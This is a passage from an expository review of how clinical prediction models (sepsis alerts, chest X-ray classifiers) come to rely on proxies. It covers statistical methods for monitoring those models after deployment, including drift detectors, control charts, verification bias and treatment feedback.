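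That larger fall is hard to interpret because another performance measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time. This measure tends to rise when the condition is more common in the sample. Perhaps the analysis kept only patients who had a lactate test, a sicker group in which sepsis is more common and harder to pick out. If so, the fall may have little to do with reliance on the order. Repeating the comparison with the same patients before and after the cut would show whether this is the case.

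Because both studies use Sepsis-3, neither can show that the model finds sepsis that doctors miss. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis excludes sepsis that no one treated. An alert for such a patient would count as a false alarm, however valuable it was. Their model's alerts were also live, so some may have prompted the orders that define a case, whereas the Boston model ran silently. A physician's chart review that included flagged patients who received no antibiotics would come closer to the target.

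The evidence that the newer alerts save lives is weaker than the evidence on how well they rank patients. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, compares 86,884 hospital stays before one health system showed clinicians Epic's scores with 14,254 stays afterward. Mortality in the later stays was 1.21%, while a model trained on the earlier period predicted 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted (43.5% against 47.0%), which is evidence against the concern that alerts lead to overtreatment.

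Part of the fall in deaths probably had another cause, such as a change in the patients or their care. According to Kamran and colleagues, sepsis contributes to about one in three American hospital deaths, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to reduce total deaths by a third. The period with visible scores also ran only from late August to December, while the earlier one covered more than a year.

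According to Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the newer version in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still had the original. A meta-analysis described in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model. Epic responded that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the current product, but the finding still matters to hospitals that run the old one.

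### When may a model use clinicians' suspicion?

Whether a model that follows clinicians' suspicion is faulty depends on whether its users need a summary of what staff already suspect or a warning before anyone suspects it. A hospital forecasting how many beds it will need next week can reasonably use every order on record, because the forecast does not have to tell doctors anything new about their patients. But a sepsis alert that follows the treating doctor's own blood culture order interrupts the doctor without providing new information.

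Some uses fall in between. In the emergency trial, the pharmacist who received the message may not have known that a doctor suspected sepsis, so a summary of that suspicion could speed up the antibiotics. A model could also help a senior nurse see which of 40 patients most worry the staff. For these uses, the relevant cut in a time-cut test is when the alert's recipient would otherwise have found out about the concern, which may be later than the first order.

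It also matters whether the score is meant for diagnosis or prognosis. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues observe that a patient's disease does not generally depend on what the doctor believes, whereas a prognosis assumes a certain standard of care. Treatment decisions are therefore a natural input for predicting survival but a poor basis for deciding whether the patient has the disease.

Even a legitimate summary depends on stable ordering habits. In Kamran and colleagues' data, 38% of lactate orders for sepsis patients came from order sets, which are bundles of tests that a doctor requests together. If a hospital added lactate to the bundle for every new admission, a model that relied on the order would raise false alarms. A hospital that accepts such a model needs to treat a change in its ordering rules as a change to the model's inputs.

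Clinicians' actions can also help check a model. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest running a model based on actions alongside one based on measurements and looking for patients on whom they disagree. In their example, a doctor reads a scan for a blood clot in the lung and then acts as though the patient is at low risk, while a model that reads the same scan rates the risk as high. The disagreement is worth investigating because either the doctor has missed a clot or the model has misread the image. This only works if the measurement-based model has no access to the doctor's orders, since it would otherwise tend to pick up the doctor's judgment from them and agree.

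## What can be detected after deployment before outcomes are known?

Once a hospital starts using a model, it may wait days, months or years to learn whether a prediction was right. Meanwhile it has the inputs, the network's activations and the predictions. A monitoring program can compare recent values of any of these with values from a reference period. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes the general method, which is to choose a measure of the difference between the two periods and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

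These signals can show changes that might stop a proxy from tracking the disease, but showing directly that it has stopped requires the diagnosis, which none of them includes.

### Drift detectors

A drift detector tests whether two samples come from the same distribution. A common measure of the difference is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, k, a formula that gives a high value to two similar items and a low value to two dissimilar ones. For reference items x and new items y:

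MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If both samples come from the same distribution, items resemble the other sample as much as their own, and the value is close to zero. To test whether a larger value could be due to chance, the program repeatedly shuffles the items between the two samples and recalculates the value each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original.

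A classifier-based test trains a network to tell reference images from new ones, then tries it on images it has not seen. If the network does better than guessing, the two sets differ. Zech and colleagues' network for recognising hospitals worked on the same principle. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of a single number, such as predicted risk, by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

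In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared these methods on 130,486 retinal images from California. They first trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy. Its sensitivity to cases needing referral ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups, although the lowest figure comes from Native American patients, who supplied only 1% of the images. A change in the patient mix could therefore change the network's overall performance. They then compared a mixed reference sample with samples drawn entirely from one subgroup, allowing a 5% false alarm rate. The table gives the share of trials in which two of the detectors found the shift after training on 1,000 images from each sample.

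| New sample consists only of | Classifier-based, 100 test images | Classifier-based, 500 test images | MMD, 100 test images | MMD, 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Images of the lowest readable quality | 81% | 100% | 15% | 42% |
| Women | 8% | 4% | 12% | 18% |

The classifier-based test also used higher-resolution images, because the MMD test needed too much memory to run at full resolution. On images as small as the MMD test's, the classifier-based test still detected the change in quality in 98% of trials with 500 test images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the grading network's predictions detected most shifts less reliably, but it needs no training on new images.

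These rates describe extreme shifts, in which every new patient belongs to the subgroup. Detection rates fell when Koch and colleagues made the shift in image quality milder. With 1,000 training images, neither detector reliably detected a change from 60% to 100% women, and even with 30,000, the classifier-based test detected it in only 79% of trials. Missing that shift would have done little harm, because the grading network was about equally accurate for both sexes.

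An alarm does not show whether the model is doing better or worse. The grading network had higher sensitivity among patients with other eye diseases than among the rest (0.82 against 0.58), but lower accuracy (0.90 against 0.94). An alarm also does not identify a proxy. A detector might raise an alarm if drains became rarer, but it might raise the same alarm after a switch to a new X-ray machine.

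### Chest X-rays around the arrival of COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift monitors on a real shift, the COVID-19 pandemic, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a Canadian hospital group. Three monitors repeatedly used MMD to compare 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one. One compared compressed versions of the images, another compared a model's predictions for 14 findings, and the third combined the two. The combined monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but it was late both times. The model's average AUROC across the findings hardly changed.

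Part of the delay came from the design. Each sample covered at least 30 days, and when fewer patients came to hospital early in the pandemic, the researchers extended the period until they had 500 images.

Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. Their result also shows that average performance may stay the same even after a dramatic shift. Stable average performance does not rule out harm, because software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports and an average over 14 findings can hide a failure in one of them. The study reports p-values for a single historical event but no detection rate, so it does not show how often the monitor would catch a similar change. The researchers also did not correct for repeated testing, and a monitor that tests every month at the 5% level will raise a false alarm about once every 20 months.

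The team also created artificial shifts by replacing part of the new sample with patients from one group. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined monitor detected a difference when the team replaced 5% with patients aged 18 to 35. It took 30% for patients over 65 and 40% for men. With only 500 images, the p-value for men never fell below 0.1, even when the team replaced half the sample. A small hospital may need months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays, during which a model that relies on a proxy that no longer works would continue to make errors.

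### Where in the network to look

A detector that compares activations may respond to changes that don't affect the model's outputs. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two chest X-ray networks. The last layer of each network computes its outputs as z = Wh + b, where h is a list of 1,024 activations and W and b are fixed. Adding any δ with Wδ = 0 to h changes the activations but not the outputs. With five outputs, 1,019 of the 1,024 independent directions have this property.

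The researchers made six such changes in a stricter form that preserved every output of each network. A monitor of the activations raised an alarm all six times, and a monitor of the outputs never did. They also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing their brightness, and compared 200 original images with 200 altered ones. The activation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%.

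The shift in mean predicted probability was the best guide to how much an alteration worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. The activation monitor estimated this no better than assuming average harm for every alteration, although it was the best guide to losses of AUROC. Both networks had fallen short of the study's minimum standard of accuracy on these images. The alterations were also artificial, and none changed how often a proxy accompanied a disease, so the result for mean predicted probability may not apply to proxies.

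### Tracking predicted risk and the proxy itself

A hospital can track the mean predicted risk on a control chart, a graph of one statistic over time with limits that mark its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a 2022 paper, recommends such charts and advises hospitals to investigate the cause when the statistic crosses a limit. If someone suspects a particular proxy, the hospital can also chart its frequency.

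Suppose a model detects only chest drains. In the hospital where the developer calibrated it, 100 of every 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, and drains appear in 80 of those and 45 of the others. The model therefore assigns a risk of 64% (80/125) to patients with a drain and about 2.3% (20/875) to patients without one. Its mean predicted risk is 10%, which matches the actual rate.

The hospital then starts X-raying most patients before treatment, and only 10 of every 100 patients with pneumothorax have a drain. The mean predicted risk falls to 5.7%, although pneumothorax is as common as before. Someone who saw only a chart of predicted risk might conclude that there were fewer cases. A chart of drain frequency would show a fall from 12.5% to 5.5%. With 1,000 X-rays a month and limits at three standard errors, the normal range is about 9.4% to 15.6%, so the drain chart would trigger an alarm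 in the first month and show why the predicted risk had fallen.

A chart like this needs a reliable way to find drains. If an automatic drain detector makes errors at a constant rate, the chart's normal level will be wrong, but changes in drain use will still be visible. If new equipment alters the detector's error rate, the chart may shift even though drain use has stayed the same.

### When only the pairing changes

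A proxy can also fail while its frequency stays the same. Suppose the hospital starts X-raying pneumothorax patients before treatment and, over the same months, opens a heart surgery unit whose patients have drains after their operations. The table shows the effect per 1,000 X-rays.

| | Before: pneumothorax | Before: no pneumothorax | After: pneumothorax | After: no pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
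| Drain | 80 | 45 | 10 | 115 |
| No drain | 20 | 855 | 90 | 785 |

In both periods, 125 images show a drain and 100 show a pneumothorax. The model still flags 125 patients and its mean predicted risk is still 10%, so neither control chart changes. But its sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 10%, and the share of flagged patients who have a pneumothorax has fallen from 64% to 8%.

Separate charts for each ward could reveal the change, because the emergency department and the surgical unit would both depart from their usual patterns. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to assess clinical AI, notes more generally that stable overall figures can hide drift within subgroups. It recommends periodic checks on newly collected patient data and monitoring of predicted risks, confidence and inputs.

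### Why confidence is a poor guide

A model that relies on drains to detect a condition will be just as confident when a patient has recovered but still has a drain, so monitoring for a fall in confidence would miss this error. Such monitoring assumes that the model will be less confident about unfamiliar patients.

Confidence-based performance estimation calculates a model's expected accuracy from its predicted risks, assuming they are well calibrated. The drain model gives each flagged patient a risk of 64%, so the method estimates that 64% of them have the disease. That is 80 of the 100 cases expected overall, so the estimated sensitivity is 80%. Both estimates are correct before the change. Afterwards, the estimates stay the same because the predictions do, but only 8% of flagged patients have the disease and the true sensitivity is 10%.

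*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) points out that this method of estimating performance is circular. It depends on calibration, which breaks when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, and it then tends to overestimate performance.

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence when they move between hospitals. They trained two types of network, ResNet and DenseNet, on CheXpert and tested them on 1,835 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a different hospital system. For pneumothorax, ResNet's AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.836 and DenseNet's from 0.935 to 0.810. Across both networks and two diseases, mean confidence in wrong predictions was between 0.70 and 0.83.

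A well-calibrated model can still make errors with high confidence. If it correctly gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk of a disease and predicts that none has it, it will be wrong for about 100 of them, each time with 90% confidence. ResNet's pneumothorax predictions were fairly well calibrated on the new data, with an average gap of 0.022 between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For pleural effusion the gap was 0.181, large enough to make any performance estimate based on those risks unreliable. Labelling may explain some of this gap, because the researchers counted uncertain cases as positive in training and excluded them from the test.

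They also tried to correct the predictions with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. They chose T using 202 images from CheXpert. On the MIMIC-CXR images, calibration hardly changed, while confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four cases, to between 0.74 and 0.86, because every T was below 1, which makes all predictions more confident, right or wrong. Good calibration on the old hospital's data gave no assurance of good calibration on the new hospital's data.

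Heatmaps suggested that a proxy caused some of the confident errors. DenseNet's map highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident and correct pneumothorax predictions and in all eight confident false alarms. The researchers suggest that the network learned that pneumothorax tended to occur there in CheXpert, perhaps because doctors often insert central venous catheters on the right, which can puncture the lung. This explanation is plausible but not established, because they examined few images and did not test the suspected proxy directly.

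### Disagreement and attributions

Comparing two models can reveal a change in the pairing between drains and pneumothorax that neither model's predictions show alone. Suppose the hospital runs the drain model beside an ideal model that examines only the lung. Before the change, they disagree about 65 patients in every 1,000: 20 with an undrained pneumothorax and 45 with a drain and no pneumothorax. Afterwards, they disagree about 205. The drain model still flags 125 patients and the lung model still flags 100, so only the rise in disagreement reveals the change. A radiologist can immediately review the patients the models disagree about, called the disagreement cases.

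A real second model would also make errors, but the comparison can still work if those errors have different causes. Solozobov notes that models trained on the same biased data may fail together, and that running several models is expensive. Retraining the same network with a new random seed is less expensive and could work, since the kidney models of D'Amour and colleagues diverged after a change in the data. However, two versions that both rely on the drain would give the same wrong answer. As in the comparison that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest, the second model needs a restriction, such as using only small patches of lung. The support for this monitor is mostly reasoning, since Solozobov proposed it without testing it, and neither Koch and colleagues nor Kore and colleagues included it in their comparisons.

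For models that use health records, a hospital can also monitor feature attributions. SHAP, a widely used method, divides each prediction into positive and negative contributions from the inputs. If a hospital began to test every patient's blood in the evening, the average contribution of test time to a kidney model's predictions might rise. An investigator could see from this which input to examine, but could not from a rise in mean predicted risk. However, Kore and colleagues warn that a growing body of statistical work disputes SHAP values as explanations. Attributions would not help in the drain example, because the model gives the same weight to the same number of drains in both periods.

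### When the inputs do not change at all

The disagreement monitor works in the drain example because a collapsed lung is visible on the X-ray, so a change in how often collapsed lungs and drains appear together is visible in the images. In other cases, the inputs don't contain the information needed to reveal the failure. A fixed model's activations, predictions, confidence and attributions all depend on its inputs, so if the joint distribution of the inputs stays the same, the distributions of these signals do too, even if many more predictions are wrong.

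Solozobov illustrated this limit by monitoring a model's inputs, scores and uncertainty on 590,540 online card transactions. The combined monitoring score departed from normal in all five 30-day windows when noise was added to three inputs, but in none when the inputs stayed the same and a growing share of frauds was labelled "legitimate". The monitors never used the labels, so they could not have detected the second change. Solozobov nevertheless rates disagreement between models as moderately able to detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Disagreement can reveal such a change only if the inputs also change or someone has retrained one of the models on newer outcomes.

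In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated how such a failure might develop. They trained a model on a survey of mental health in the technology industry to predict whether a person had sought treatment. Its most important input was whether mental health problems interfered with the person's work. They then weakened the link between this input and treatment by half over 20 steps, so that people who reported the same problems became less likely to seek treatment. Precision, the share of flagged people who had sought treatment, fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

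No monitor gave a reliable alarm. One, which looked for unusual combinations of inputs, never raised an alarm. Another compared the distribution of each of the 22 inputs with its reference and raised alarms at 14 of the 21 points tested, beginning when the link had weakened by only 5% and precision was still 0.78. Lafrance and colleagues attribute these alarms to chance, because the program checked so many inputs each time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged at least one input at nine points, including age at eight of them. The simulated change could not affect age, so the simulator may not have reproduced people's ages exactly. A hospital using these monitors would have had no way to connect the alarms to the failure.

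The researchers also tested whether SHAP could have identified the weak point beforehand. They took the five inputs with the largest SHAP values and weakened the link between each and the outcome by up to half. Precision fell below 0.70, their minimum, only when they weakened the link for work interference. They conclude that a high SHAP value does not show that a model will fail if that input's link to the outcome changes. But work interference also had the largest SHAP value, about six times the next largest, so the ranking would have been a sensible guide to which link to test first.

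The team then gave a monitor the true outcomes after various delays and had it raise an alarm when precision fell by more than five percentage points. They assumed 300 predictions a day, so each step lasted about 1.7 days. With immediate outcomes, the first alarm came at step 6. With a week's delay, it came at step 10. With a month's delay, no alarm came before the simulation ended after about five weeks, although the drop at step 6 would have become detectable about a week after the end. With a year's delay, the model would have made about 110,000 more predictions before the same drop was detected.

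## What can be detected once outcomes arrive?

Once doctors have confirmed diagnoses, a hospital can count a model's errors instead of inferring them from changes in the inputs. Lafrance and colleagues assumed in their simulation that every outcome would eventually arrive. In a hospital, many outcomes never arrive, because doctors mostly run confirmatory tests on patients who seem ill or whom the model has flagged. Doctors also treat flagged patients, which changes those patients' outcomes.

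A hospital needs more than one measure to monitor a model. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which seven models for acute kidney injury kept ranking patients about equally well for nine years while their calibration deteriorated. A chart of AUROC, which measures only ranking, would have missed this. The hospital can chart sensitivity from confirmed cases, and positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the condition) from the outcomes of flagged patients. To check calibration, it can add up the predicted risks and compare the total with the number of cases. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 500 patients a 10% risk, chance alone will rarely produce fewer than 37 cases or more than 63.

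### Control charts and repeated tests

A control chart is meant to distinguish a real change from ordinary fluctuation. The simplest kind tests each month's figure separately, which works for sudden, large changes. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence across cases, so it can also detect a small change that persists. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots a running average in which recent cases count most.

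*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the CUSUM formula for yes-or-no outcomes. Applied to missed diagnoses, it needs an acceptable miss rate, θ₀, and a higher rate worth detecting, θ₁. After each confirmed case, the score changes as follows:

new score = max(0, old score + W)

W is ln(θ₁/θ₀) if the model missed the case, which raises the score, and ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)) if the model found it, which lowers the score. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long run of found cases does not offset later misses.

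The hypothetical pneumothorax classifier had a sensitivity of 87% in the hospital that supplied its training data and 59% in an emergency department. Its miss rates were therefore 13% and 41%, which makes W about 1.15 for a miss and −0.39 for a success. If the chart raises an alarm when the score exceeds 4, a fall in sensitivity to 59% triggers an alarm after about 15 confirmed cases on average. If sensitivity stays at 87%, a false alarm occurs about once in 500 cases. At ten cases a month, the delay is about six weeks and a false alarm occurs about every four years. A lower limit would shorten the delay but make false alarms more frequent.

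*Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* compared four types of chart on simulated rates of unnecessary bone scans. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart detected changes earliest, and the chart that plotted each period's proportion was slowest. The study did not involve an AI model, and the ranking may differ for other sizes of change.

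Repeated testing requires a correction because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, a hospital that tests for a fall in sensitivity every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and a 71% chance in two years. A sequential test keeps the total chance of a false alarm over the whole period below a chosen level. The crudest way to do this is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each of 12 monthly tests uses a level of about 0.4%. Each alarm then requires stronger evidence, so real changes take longer to detect. Separate charts for several subgroups require a further correction.

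### How long it takes to collect enough cases

The 95% confidence interval around a proportion p measured from n cases extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) either way. With 50 confirmed pneumothoraces and a measured sensitivity of 87%, the interval runs from 78% to 96%. At ten cases a month, collecting 50 takes five months. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many cases, which would take 20 months to collect.

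Sensitivity takes longer to measure in a subgroup. A classifier that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax fails in patients without one. If 80% of pneumothorax patients have a drain, the hospital sees only two undrained cases a month and needs 25 months to collect 50. After five months it has ten, and a measured sensitivity of 55% would have a confidence interval of roughly 30 points either way.

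### A proposal for testing with few labels

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal hypothesis tests that have known error rates. It cites a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Published experience with monitoring is also scarce, according to *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the Mayo Clinic. The clinic uses 17 radiology algorithms it developed itself.

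Under the proposal, the hospital first tests for a change in the data. If it finds one, it tests whether the model's performance has suffered. One test is whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerated amount since before deployment. Another is whether it has fallen below a fixed minimum.

The choice of τ affects how large a drop in sensitivity the test can detect. Suppose the classifier's sensitivity was 87% and the hospital tolerates a drop of five points. With 50 confirmed cases, a test at the 5% level would raise an alarm only if the measured sensitivity were about 70% or lower.

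The hospital can also record whether each prediction was correct, then test whether the joint distribution of correctness and patient characteristics has changed. This can reveal that errors have become concentrated in one group even though average accuracy has stayed the same. In the drain example, the test works only if the recorded characteristics include whether the patient has a drain, or if the drain is detectable in the image features the test uses.

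The tests assume that patients within each period are independent draws from one distribution. Repeated X-rays of the same patient and seasonal changes within a period violate this assumption. Dolin and colleagues leave out causal analysis, so their tests do not correct for the effects of treatment. Their position paper does not include a hospital trial of the whole procedure.

The proposal is weaker against proxies than against other faults for two reasons. A comparison with the period before deployment cannot reveal a proxy that was already causing the same errors then, although a minimum standard for each subgroup could. Waiting for a detectable change in the data is also risky, because the drift detectors that Koch and Kore tested missed many partial shifts.

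### Choosing which cases an expert reviews

Expert review is expensive, so it matters which cases experts review. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) criticises earlier methods for sampling cases uniformly. Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing the cases where the model's predictions are most uncertain, because errors are often most common there. This works better for finding errors caused by blurred images than errors caused by learned proxies, which the model often makes with high confidence.

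Disagreement between two models is a better guide to which cases an expert should review. Before the hospital in the earlier example changed its practice, the drain-only model and the ideal lung model disagreed about 65 of every 1,000 X-rays, including all 20 pneumothoraces that the drain-only model missed. An expert who can review 100 of the 1,000 X-rays would see all 20 by reviewing the 65 disagreements and 35 of the others at random. If all 100 were chosen at random, the expert would see only two of the missed cases on average.

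The selected cases do not represent all patients, so the hospital must weight each reviewed case by 1/π, where π is that case's chance of selection.

| | X-rays | Reviewed | Weight | Pneumothoraces missed by the model | Pneumothoraces found by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 65 | 65 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Models agree | 935 | 35 | 26.7 | 0 | 3 on average |

Without weights, the estimated sensitivity is 3/23, or 13%. With weights, the three detected cases count as 80, and the estimate is the correct 80/100. The weighted counts would be right on average over many such reviews (they are unbiased), but they are imprecise. If the random part had contained two detected cases instead of three, the estimated sensitivity would have been 73%.

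The hospital still has to review some cases on which the models agree, because only those reviews can reveal mistakes that both models make. If the expert reviewed only disagreements, the cases of agreement would have no chance of being selected, and weighting the reviewed cases could not correct for their absence.

### When only flagged patients get the confirmatory test

A model's output can determine which of its errors people discover. Suppose the hospital confirms pneumothorax with a CT scan but scans only the patients whom the drain-only model flags. The scans confirm 80 cases and show that 45 alarms were false. The measured positive predictive value of 64% is correct, but nobody finds the 20 patients with an undrained pneumothorax, so sensitivity appears to be 100% instead of 80%. Statisticians call this verification bias and knew of it in diagnostic testing long before clinical AI.

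Scanning a random tenth of the unflagged patients would reveal two of the missed cases on average. Counting each as ten restores the estimate of 80%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 80/82, or 98%. If doctors choose which unflagged patients to scan, they will probably choose the sickest, and a weight of ten would exaggerate the number of missed cases.

The problem is more serious when no radiologist reads the images that a model classifies as normal. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that the usual audits, which look for discrepancies between readings, are then unavailable. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of these X-rays, and warns against relying on reports of harm, because hospitals report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

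### When treatment changes the outcome

When staff treat patients in response to a model's alerts, the treatment can make useful predictions look wrong. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate under usual care. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent half of these deteriorations. Only 20 of the flagged patients then deteriorate, so the observed predictive value is 20%, although it would have been 40% under usual care.

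Measured sensitivity falls too. If another ten patients deteriorate without being flagged, the model identified 40 of the 50 patients at risk, or 80%. But because treatment prevented 20 deteriorations, the records show only 30, of which 20 were flagged, or 67%. More effective treatment would lower both measured sensitivity and predictive value. A failing proxy could also halve the predictive value, and the outcomes alone would not distinguish that failure from successful treatment. Discarding late predictions, as in the time-cut test, does not help, because the early alert changed the outcome.

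The distortion can enter the next version of the model. If developers retrain it on these outcomes, it may learn that the patients it used to flag are at low risk. Staff would then stop treating them, and more of them would deteriorate.

### Withheld alerts, randomised alerts and adjustment

One remedy is to withhold the alerts from some patients and observe their outcomes. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping a group of patients whose care the score does not guide, and using their outcomes to update the model. The same outcomes can be used to monitor it. The paper gives methods for choosing the group's size and demonstrates them on a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A larger group gives a better updated score but leaves more patients without the benefit of the current one.

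In the example above, if the hospital withholds alerts for 20 of the 100 flagged patients, about eight deteriorate, and the hospital correctly estimates the predictive value at 40%. But the confidence interval extends 21 percentage points either way, and staff could have prevented about four of the deteriorations. To narrow the interval to ten points either way, the hospital would have to withhold alerts for about 92 flagged patients, which would lead to about 18 preventable deteriorations.

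If the hospital withholds alerts from one ward or for one month, the patients affected may differ from the others. Randomising the alerts avoids this problem and measures whether they improve outcomes, as the emergency department trial of Epic's sepsis alerts did. The hospital can withhold alerts less often from patients at higher risk if it records each patient's chance of having them withheld and weights each outcome by the inverse of that chance. But a patient whose alerts were withheld with a 5% chance then counts as 20 patients, so a few outcomes can dominate the estimate. Randomisation is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether the alerts help, and withholding them for monitoring is hard to defend once a trial has shown that they save lives.

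Adjustment uses ordinary records and withholds nothing. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) monitor only the untreated patients. These patients are usually at lower risk than the rest, so their average results are misleading. The researchers instead compare patients with the same predicted risk over time and check whether their rate of bad outcomes has changed. This is valid under either of two conditions:

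- Among patients with the same predicted risk and the same other recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment.
- Doctors do use unrecorded information, but the resulting bias stays constant.

To illustrate the second condition, suppose 40% of flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment, but doctors leave untreated only those who look well, and 20% of these deteriorate. The rate among untreated patients is then 20 points too low as an estimate for all flagged patients. If that error stays constant, a fall from 20% to 10% among untreated patients still means a ten-point fall among all flagged patients. The condition fails if doctors begin to distrust the model and rely more on their own judgment. In the worst case the team simulated, doctors' habits changed at the same moment as the model's performance, and the chance of detecting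 the problem fell by 30%.

Doctors' trust in the model also reduces the evidence, because if they treat nearly every flagged patient, few untreated ones remain. In the team's simulations, this substantially delayed detection when the change mainly affected high-risk patients. The method has been demonstrated once on real records, with a calculator for nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the chart raised an alarm for a version of the calculator that was left unchanged, while a version that the researchers kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

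The later paper *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six monitoring designs that combine three criteria with two sources of data: patients randomly assigned to treatment, and patients whose doctors chose the treatment. Its example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and the treatment is a follow-up appointment. The table shows the assumptions each design requires.

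| Criterion | Random treatment | Doctors choose treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above a minimum | Every patient could have received either option | The same, and the records contain all the reasons for treatment that matter |
| Predictive values stay above a minimum in named subgroups | As above | As above |
| Predicted risks are not too extreme in any subgroup | No further assumption | The records contain all the reasons for treatment that matter |

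The designs in the first two rows weight each outcome by the inverse of the patient's chance of receiving the treatment they received. When doctors choose the treatment, the hospital must first estimate those chances in a preliminary study, during which it does not monitor the model. The designs in the third row need neither weights nor a preliminary study.

Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden change in patients' risk in 12 settings and limited the chance of a false alarm to 10% over 4,000 patients. Among the designs that corrected for treatment, the third criterion was consistently the most likely to detect the change. A chart that did not correct for treatment was the fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because treatment had already lowered the observed predictive value, but it could be among the slowest in other settings. Randomisation sped up detection only when the change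 affected outcomes under the treatment doctors would otherwise have chosen less often.

For this example, the researchers favour using the third criterion with ordinary records. It is also the most relevant to proxies, since a model that relies on drains overestimates risk for recovered patients who still have one. But the simulated charts followed all patients, one known subgroup and everyone outside it, so someone would still have to specify patients with drains as the subgroup to monitor. An alarm may also mean that the model was poorly calibrated from the start. The hospital cannot check from its own data whether the records contain every reason for treatment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of treatment feedback, likewise notes that such monitoring relies on being able to identify the model's causal effect.

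### Labels extracted from radiology reports

Radiology reports are a readily available source of outcomes, and a language model can read thousands of them. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used nine language model agents to find mentions of bleeding inside the skull in CT reports, to assess a triage tool already in use. The performance analysis excluded ambiguous and incomplete reports. If those reports describe the hardest images, excluding them makes the tool look more accurate than it is.

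Even a small error rate in the labels can distort the results. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the effect on a diagnostic model that made no errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the language model labels all of them correctly but wrongly labels 10% of the other 900 as having it. The diagnostic model agrees with 100 of the 190 positive labels, so its measured sensitivity is 53%. The paper's abstract gives the error rate for this figure as 5%, but its results section gives 10%, which fits the arithmetic. An error rate of 5% would give a sensitivity of 69%.

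Chavoshi and colleagues ran their random trials with label errors that were independent of the model's errors. Such errors usually make a good model look worse. Errors that the labels and the model share are more dangerous because they make a faulty model look better. Suppose the language model labels every report that mentions a chest drain as a pneumothorax. After the drain-only model's hospital changed its practice, 125 of every 1,000 X-rays showed a drain. The drain-only model flags those 125, and the language model labels the same 125 as positive. Measured sensitivity and predictive value are both 100%, while the true figures are 10% and 8%.

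Even a correctly read report can hide a model's error if the radiologist saw the model's output first. If that output reassures the radiologist, who then overlooks an undrained pneumothorax, the report will record no pneumothorax and the missed case will count as a success. Sepsis alerts pose a similar problem when they prompt the orders used to define a case.

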